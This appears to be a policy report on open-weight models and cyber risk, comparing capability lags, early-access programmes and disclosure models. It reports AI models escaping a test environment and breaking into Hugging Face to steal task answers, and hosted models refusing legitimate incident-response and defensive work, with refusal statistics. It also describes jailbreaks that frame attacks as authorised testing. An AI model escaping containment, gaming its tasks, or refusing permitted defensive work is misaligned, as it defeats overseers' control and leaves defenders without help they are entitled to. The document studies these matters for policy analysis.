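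Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's base model in longer and more varied task environments, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that some of this training was practice on cyber tasks. A crackdown on distillation would not stop a developer from training a model this way.

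A state can also rely on its own companies. In June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 said that its Tulongfeng system had reached the level of Mythos by combining AI models with security data and automated tools. Nobody has independently verified the claim. If it is even partly true, withholding weights may give Western defenders no lead over some Chinese organisations. However, Pukar Hamal, the founder of SecurityPal AI, told Axios for *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. Even so, an agency that only wants to find software flaws doesn't need the best general model.

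### Older open models with better tools

An attacker can also improve the software around an already available open model. This software, called a harness, gives the model tools, splits up its task and checks its output. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open models trailed Opus at finding flaws in harder programs, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. One open model, GLM-5.1, matched Opus throughout.

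The security company Aisle claimed in June 2026 that its system of AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells that system, so the claim needs independent checking. Axios also noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos.

This route favours experts, because somebody has to build the harness, recognise a real flaw among false alarms and decide what to do with it. Finding flaws is also only part of an attack. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attack scenarios it was tested on. The model often completed the early stages but failed to carry its progress through the rest. A skilled attacker can do the remaining steps by hand, but a beginner can't.

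### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI's July 2026 study gives the most careful public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways and looked for the closed models that had performed about as well.

The first test had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does. Eight required ten or more years of experience, while a technically educated person who knew little about security could do the 18 easiest. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model had ten runs, and its score was the average number of steps it completed.

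| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

UK AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on these results. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The new range fits the leading open model, GLM-5.2, better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when released.

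The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who tried again when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task.

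UK AISI attached several caveats to the comparison:

- It did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
- The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models lost nothing by setting off alarms.
- The testers had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so they treat the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. They also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.
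- The results cover only cyber skills.
- Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and the measured lag doesn't predict whether open models would repeat them as quickly.

The last caveat matters most for anyone planning a delay, because the lag for Mythos Preview's skills might have been longer than average. In early July it appeared to be. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 overall, but its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a wide gap on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. The test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack on each.

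UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. On average it reached step 17 of the network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, but it never gained full control of the target program, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

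Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 completed the same 32 steps in two of ten runs in an earlier UK AISI test. Ten runs are too few to distinguish Kimi K3's one success from GPT-5.5's two, and Kimi K3 came out only about three months after GPT-5.5, so this result makes the gap look smaller.

### Whether GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published the weights after a short delay. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They based this on GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks on software by itself. Mythos Preview dates from April. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

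| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| ExploitBench, reported score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CyberGym, finding known flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different test |

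*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the first row. The gap of six successes in 410 attempts could be chance, so the two models are about equal on this test. Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks from its own benchmark. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of them, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, though the finding that a free model matches its restricted one doesn't flatter the company. Other evidence mostly supports the result. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two testers may have used different set-ups. In September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. That estimate fits with Mythos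 Preview's appearance in April, four months before August.

The models can also find flaws that nobody knew about. At Anthropic, GLM-5.3 worked on a browser for a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, and built an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a similar attack on Firefox. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes Epoch's attack and notes that even with a working exploit, an attacker must still get people to visit the page.

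Open models may lag further behind closed ones at carrying an attack all the way through a network than at writing one exploit. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, the best result the company had seen from an open model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times).

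Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 benefited from remembering code it had seen in training. In tests with flaws planted in open-source code, the model recalled parts of the code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so recall doesn't necessarily favour either open or closed models. But it makes scores for finding known flaws, such as CyberGym's, less reliable than results from attacks on previously unknown ones.

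GLM-5.3 was therefore comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but it had not caught up with Mythos 5. The public tests don't show whether it matches Mythos Preview in long operations.

### What closed access still costs an attacker

The provider of a hosted model can keep logs, ban accounts and warn victims, as Anthropic did in 2025. An attacker with open weights avoids these measures and can also retrain the model for particular targets, as Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios. Saxe thinks open models are so useful to criminal and quasi-state groups because of this privacy. He argues that no single task holds these groups back, so a private agent that helps with many tasks could change their work more than a better flaw-finder they can't use freely.

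It is less clear how much the provider's controls slow an attacker. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the method, but none of those methods worked against safeguarded Claude models. The 64% came from presenting an attack as authorised testing. The hacker in the OALABS case had told Opus 4.5 roughly the same thing, with complete success. Anthropic's newer safeguards may be better, or its tests may not capture what a patient attacker does over a thousand sessions. The nonprofit Far.ai also found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeated the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A closed developer can at least fix such a weakness, and the attacker then has to find another.

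CAISI's four-month lag is measured from the best existing capability, which these controls keep out of most attackers' reach. CAISI tested the American models with their surrounding safeguards switched off, and its September comparison included models that only vetted users could get. For someone limited to ordinary hosted accounts, GLM-5.3 may have been more useful for attack than anything available the day before its release.

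A delay probably hinders state agencies least. They can misuse hosted models, as in the 2025 campaign, tolerate some bans, and draw on domestic developers. A delay hinders organised criminals more, because they have the skill to use a strong exploit-building model but cannot build one or pass vetting. They are close to what Shevlane and Dafoe called the Goldilocks zone. They waited a little under five months for exploit-building skills like Mythos Preview's, from early April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. They could use weaker models in the meantime.

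It is less clear how much withholding weights slows low-skill attackers. If the closed model is on general sale, they can already pay to use it. If it is restricted, they have to wait for the weights, and some will get little from them even then. In one Anthropic test, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention, but the human was a security researcher. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that much of the AI-written attack code found in real use was poor, and that criminals' skill with AI had not caught up with their ambitions. Attackers without those skills may have to wait until another criminal turns the weights into a cheap tool and sells it.

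## Early access programmes for selected defenders

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still let chosen defenders use the model on the developer's servers. Those defenders can start work while attackers are still looking for a substitute, so the delay need not be equally long for both sides. This is the main reply to the objection that withholding weights slows defenders as much as attackers. Early access works only if the chosen defenders finish their repairs before attackers catch up, and it helps other organisations only as far as those repairs reach them.

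### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. These organisations use the model to find flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and to run practice attacks. They access it through Anthropic or a large cloud company and never receive the weights.

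Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme.

The first group consisted mostly of large American companies. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements first, and that for most members a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing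 cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

That brought Glasswing to about 200 members. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so Glasswing had admitted at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

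### OpenAI's wider scheme

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to the highest tiers of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It had trained the model to refuse fewer security requests so that defenders could test their own systems. According to an AFP report in The Standard, OpenAI said Trusted Access covered thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, but did not name any of them. OpenAI also has another programme for defenders, called Daybreak.

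OpenAI objected to having a company "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and wanted more automated and objective checks on who users were and what they were doing. Anthropic had started with the owners of widely used software, so a few fixes could protect many people. OpenAI's approach could reach a consultant or a hospital analyst who would not be invited to join Glasswing, but its thousands of accounts also gave impostors and thieves more chances to gain access. Identity checks reduce that risk. The hacker in the OALABS case got past refusals by insisting that he had permission, and a provider that knows who its users are can at least test such a claim.

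Anthropic and OpenAI gained influence over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Ee and Kraprayoon's *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) supports restricted access as a way to buy time, but acknowledges that it makes developers' claims harder to check.

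### How access widened

In June Anthropic put Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class model, on general sale with safeguards that block security work useful for both attack and defence. In August it began offering Mythos 5's defensive results without direct access to the model. Companies on its Enterprise plans could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, and security vendors could build the model into their products. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone who receives only a patch or an alert cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers.

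On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams lighter safeguards on its less capable models. The merged programme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
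| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individual applicants show a government identity document, describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks and evidence of skill. A small testing firm with neither an accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a flaw can still qualify if it has a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent proof of work. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier.

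The tiers give very different amounts of help. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multi-stage attack scenarios under each set of safeguards. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model completed four attempts under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic presumably meant the Defense Access safeguards to stop most of these attacks. But a hospital that wants to simulate an intrusion on its own network needs Red Team Access or an outside firm that has it, and that firm needs Anthropic's separate approval to use the model for clients.

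Small firms therefore had no general way to get Mythos until October, six months after the first Glasswing members got it. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month. In the meantime, these firms could use other models, including an Opus model with lighter safeguards or, if they qualified, GPT-5.4-Cyber. But for Mythos-level exploit-building, the objection applies well to them, because attackers could download a comparable model before the firms could apply for Mythos.

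Approved organisations can also lose access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the US government once ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Organisations that cannot send their data to a provider may be unable to join, since the programme normally requires Anthropic to retain data from participants' use.

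### The model in software disclosure

Giving defenders a head start is an old practice in software security. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker in private and publishes the details later. *Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long this delay should be. In the model, a coordinator sets the publication date and the maker decides when to issue a fix. Publishing at once tells attackers about a flaw that nobody can yet repair, but never publishing gives the maker less reason to hurry, so the best deadline is somewhere in between. The industry settled on about 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

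In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for this to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must fix it before attackers find it independently, and users must install the fix before attackers can work out from it how to exploit the flaw. AI makes all three harder to meet. Different people with capable models can find the same flaw cheaply, and the time needed to turn a published patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

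Landolt and colleagues propose that laboratories create the head start instead, by giving new models to defenders first. Commey also compares early access to reporting a software flaw privately to its maker. The developer waits for defenders to deploy protections, much as someone who reports a flaw waits for the maker to patch it. The risk during the wait is that attackers find a substitute model, whereas with a flaw the risk is that they rediscover it.

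Unlike a disclosure deadline, which pushes a particular company to fix a particular flaw, a model's release date puts pressure on no one in particular. A rival can also cut the head start short without warning by publishing comparable weights.

### Two paths of unequal length

In the release game, a laboratory first chooses how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers while defenders use it. A defender and an attacker then race over one, two or three flaws, and each can take one action a week.

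The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch that users still have to install, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit. The attacker can then attack every week, though the damage shrinks as users update. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also save time by comparing the old and new versions of the program and building an exploit from the difference.

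Shipping always takes one week. Every other step has a fixed weekly chance of success, κ (kappa), which depends on the player's AI model. Such a step takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the average time along a path is the sum of its steps' averages. With Opus 4.6, the estimated chances are 0.22 for finding a flaw and 0.14 for writing an exploit, so the attacker takes about 11.7 weeks on average (1/0.22 + 1/0.14). The defender has the same 0.22 chance of finding the flaw, then 0.24 for writing a patch and 0.29 for testing it. Including the week for shipping, the defender takes about 13.2 weeks on average.

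The same sum for other combinations gives:

| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides upgrade to Mythos Preview, the defender speeds up by three weeks and the attacker by 4.6 weeks, so the attacker's average lead doubles. The defender gains less because it still has to write and test a patch and get it installed, whichever model it uses. If only the defender upgrades, it ships its patch about a week and a half before the attacker is ready.

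The number of steps is only part of the explanation. Using the estimates for GPT-4o, a much older model, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would have an exploit after about 39, because GPT-4o was so poor at writing exploits that the shorter path didn't put the attacker ahead. Moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview raised the chance of writing an exploit from 0.14 to 0.26, but the chance of writing a patch only from 0.24 to 0.31. Early access is therefore most useful when a new model improves attack more than defence.

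The game scores each release policy by the damage attackers do, plus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better for the defender. When both sides have the same model, upgrading it step by step from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview barely changes the score (−13.79 to −13.22), while attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the score improves to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. Withholding the new model from both sides does not give the defender this advantage.

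The laboratory also loses something with each week of delay. Taking that loss into account, its best choice for Mythos Preview is to give defenders 24 weeks of early access when the two sides race over two flaws, and 12 weeks when they race over one.

### How far to trust the 168 days

Landolt and colleagues estimated the chances of success behind this result rather than measuring them. They had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who read benchmark results and estimated each chance. To allow for error, they redrew the estimates 150 times for each upgrade from one model to the next. Giving defenders early access was the best policy in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview and in 80 to 87% for the earlier upgrades. The result therefore holds despite disagreement among the simulated experts, but it could still be wrong if they all make the same mistake, which is a real possibility when one model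 plays all five.

The right length for the head start is less certain than the case for having one. It depends on the assumed loss from delay. Landolt and colleagues chose a value in the range where the best option is neither immediate release nor the longest possible wait. They say their model identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration.

Two other assumptions matter more for open weights. First, the attacker in the game stays a generation behind for as long as the laboratory wishes. A 168-day head start that began with Glasswing on 7 April would have lasted until 22 September, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Second, the game covers at most three flaws, because the calculations become too large beyond that. Going from one flaw to two doubled the best length for the head start, and Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Real defenders,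 unlike the one in the game, can work on many flaws at once, but the result suggests that a long queue of repairs needs more time than either of the figures above.

The game is also generous to the defender in one respect, since it lets the defender see exactly how far the attacker has got.

### The odds of finishing in time

In Commey's mathematical model, chosen defenders get the AI model at time zero and need a random time, T_P, to put working protection in place. The developer releases the AI model publicly after τ (tau) years. Sophisticated attackers find a substitute at time T_S, which may be before the public release. The head start is useful only if T_P comes before both T_S and τ.

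Let μ (mu) be the yearly rate at which defenders finish, with λ again the attackers' rate. The chance that defenders finish at around time *t*, with attackers still empty-handed, is proportional to μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt). Adding this up from time zero to τ gives the probability of a useful head start:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first part, μ/(μ + λ), is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the developer never released the model. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release. A longer head start raises only the second part, so P can never exceed μ/(μ + λ).

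Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5, an average of 4.8 months to put protection in place, and keeps λ at 0.95. The table applies the formula to head starts of four and seven months, the range that UK AISI measured for the open-weight lag, and to a less favourable case from the paper:

| Rates per year | Head start | Defenders finish first | Attackers find a substitute first | Neither finishes before release |
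|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 | 4 months | 50% | 19% | 32% |
| μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 | 7 months | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| μ = 0.5, λ = 4 | 12 months | 11% | 88% | 1% |

In the baseline, three extra months raise the chance of success by 13 percentage points, mostly because slow defenders get time to finish. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time. In the bottom row, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so nearly all of the year is wasted.

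Like Commey's other rates, these are assumptions, so the percentages are not forecasts for any real programme. But they depend heavily on the speed of repair. If defenders need nine months on average, like the scanner maker in the earlier example, instead of 4.8, the chance of success in seven months falls from 63% to 43%.

Using the open-weight lag as the length of the head start also double-counts the risk that a rival will publish a comparable model, because Commey's λ already includes it. Even on the generous assumption that λ is zero, meaning that attackers have no other route, defenders would have only a 57% chance of finishing within four months and a 77% chance within seven.

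The formula treats success as all or nothing. A hospital that installs a fix a week after attackers get the model has missed the head start, but it is still much better off than one that never installs it. Commey also leaves out fixes that don't work and possible leaks of the capability by programme members, both of which would lower the real chances of success. Members may also make a few urgent repairs faster than a constant rate would predict, and work through the long list that follows more slowly.

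### What reaches everyone else

Landolt's game and Commey's formula both treat thousands of organisations as one defender. Commey's comparison of release policies does include coverage, assuming that a defender-first window reaches 48% of the defenders whom open weights would reach. No programme has published a comparable figure, and Glasswing's members were a far smaller share if every organisation counts equally.

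Glasswing can help many organisations beyond its members, because its members maintain software that huge numbers of people use. A hospital outside the programme probably runs Microsoft's or Apple's operating systems, uses Chrome and may have Cisco equipment in its network. When a member fixes a flaw in one of these products, the hospital gets the repair as an ordinary update, without needing access to the model or knowing how anyone found the flaw.

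The head start doesn't protect hospital systems that no programme member maintains, such as a booking system that a local contractor wrote, a badly configured firewall, or a scanner whose maker never got access. If half of the flaws an intruder could use are in software that members maintain, and members have a 63% chance of fixing each one in time, the programme deals with about 31% of the flaws before attackers catch up. The hospital must also install the updates. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of 63 days for repairs, so in their game a patch takes nine weeks to reach every user. On their estimates for Mythos Preview, the average patch ships after ten weeks and reaches everyone after about 19. GLM-5.3's weights appeared about 20 weeks after Mythos Preview, which would have been just enough time for a flaw that defenders started on immediately, but too little for one that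 waited in a queue.

When a member ships a patch for shared software, attackers can compare versions and learn where the flaw was, even if they could not have found it themselves. This can also leave organisations that update slowly, such as a hospital that takes months, worse off for a while. In Landolt's game, attackers rely on comparing versions most when users install updates slowly. This method accounts for up to 21% of their exploits with one flaw and 54% with two.

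Ee and Kraprayoon argue that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for using access to protect hospitals, utilities and ports. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which saves lives only if somebody uses the time to make and distribute a vaccine. China's early Covid-19 controls worked, but the country suffered a wave of deaths when it lifted them, because its vaccines were weaker and too few old people had taken them.

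One proposal is for governments to decide which organisations need help first, pay for tools that fit those organisations' systems, and send engineers to install them. Governments could start with companies that already protect many customers, such as cloud providers and firms that run security for others, or with services where an attack would do the most damage, such as water and power. A small example already exists in the United States, where the UPGRADE programme is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building digital replicas of hospitals in which to test the tools.

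Anthropic took the first of these approaches in August, when it decided to put Mythos 5 inside other companies' security products. This could reach a four-person hospital team that would never apply for access itself, if the team already buys one of those products and has time to act on what the product finds.

Commey recommends that developers tie early access to results, such as tested patches, open-source components covered and help for organisations that cannot make repairs themselves. A developer that followed this advice would know when its defenders were ready and could withhold its own weights until then, but it could not make other developers wait.

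## When hosted models refuse legitimate security work

A hospital outside the early access programmes can still buy an ordinary account on a hosted model, but the provider's safeguards may block requests from the hospital's security team. Developers train the model to decline some requests, and separate programs called classifiers scan the conversation as it happens. SecurityWeek reports that when a classifier flags something in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, the model stops writing while a second model reviews the conversation. Some cases also lead to a check on the customer's account.

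Most of this checking works on text, and attackers and defenders write much the same text. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks "how does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism keeps an intruder's program running after a restart. Both an analyst removing the program and a criminal writing one need the answer. The difference is who owns the machine and what the person does next, but the text doesn't show either, and both people can claim to have permission.

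Refusals are the biggest problem when defenders have to handle the attacker's own material. To analyse malware, they paste it into the model and ask what each part does. To reconstruct an intrusion from logs, they submit the attacker's commands and often the exploit too. A team testing its own systems asks for a working attack, as a criminal would.

The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a typical case from May. Its writer asked Claude Code to explain a script from a worm that searched for Claude Code's own files, including which files the script looked for, how it encoded them and where it sent them. A company would need those answers to find out whether it had lost anything, but they would also help someone copy the worm. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request and pointed the writer to Anthropic's verification programme.

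### Hugging Face's response in July 2026

Hugging Face ran into the same problem during a real intrusion. Early on 9 July 2026 an AI agent began a campaign that reached the company's internal systems and lasted until 13 July, when the security team cut off the agent's network access. Hugging Face did not know who was behind it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing on hacking tasks with their refusals reduced. They had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the tasks.

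A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped detect the intrusion. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that, according to the company's later timeline, several monitoring tools had produced signals during the attack but no one connected them in time. The responders then had more than 17,000 recorded events, too many to piece together by hand.

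Hugging Face started with hosted models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explained that the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and that the providers' guardrails blocked these requests. The disclosure did not name the providers, but the technical timeline, published on 27 July, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

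The team switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had published the month before, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. AI agents built on the model went through the whole log to rebuild the sequence of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The attacker had cut its code into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. GLM-5.2 helped the team decipher most of this material, according to a timeline summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the key.

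The finished reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face wrote that its approach took hours where such work would usually take days. The approach also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, inside the company. That would have been a benefit even if Opus had answered every question, because using Opus would have meant sending the credentials to another company.

### How much one incident can show

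The case shows that leading hosted models can refuse much of the genuine incident response work a company urgently needs, and that a month-old open model can do the job well enough. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, describes a similar but less urgent case. His team asked Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of the team's own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other offered to continue with a weaker model.

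Neither case shows how often such refusals happen. Hugging Face published no count of refused requests. It compared the hours its analysis took with the days the usual way of working would take, but it did not run the same logs through an unfiltered closed model. Opus or Fable without the filters might have been faster or more accurate than GLM-5.2, or no better.

The case also provides little evidence about attackers. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* points out that people had expected open models to be used for attack and closed ones for defence, the reverse of what happened. Withholding open weights would not have slowed the attacking models, because they belonged to a closed laboratory. But the laboratory had reduced their refusals for an internal test, and one of them was never meant for release, so the case doesn't show what an ordinary criminal could get.

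Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The responders did have worse access than the attacker, but the immediate cause was the providers' filters. A permissive hosted model would have solved that part of the problem without anyone publishing weights. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

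### How often hosted models refuse

Campbell's team, at the company Scale AI, made the most direct measurement of refusals in defensive work. They used 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The study covered three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%, or 12.2% overall. The rate depended heavily on the task:

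| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero refusal rate for log analysis seems to conflict with Hugging Face's experience. But Hugging Face's logs were full of working attack code, and the students' logs may have been more ordinary. Anthropic had also added real-time classifiers to its models in April 2026, long after it released the model in the study.

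The models also refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of requests that stated the defender's role or authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that did not, and 50% of requests that combined such a statement with attack vocabulary. Students may have mentioned their authorisation mostly when asking for riskier things, which would explain part of the difference. To check, the researchers removed these statements from the refused requests and tried again, and the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model may answer on a second attempt what it declined on the first.

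The same kind of claim worked for the hacker in the OALABS case, but he was using newer models and could keep rewording his requests, whereas the students' requests were each tried only once. The two results suggest that a claim of permission is a poor basis for either granting or refusing a request.

These percentages need some caution because Campbell's team counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, and identified refusals by matching phrases in the replies. The 2024 models are also several generations old, so the study doesn't show how often a current model would refuse a hospital's analyst.

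OpenAI has published figures for its 2026 models, but on different work. Its internal benchmark measures how often a model completes advanced requests such as chaining exploits together, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* gives the results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
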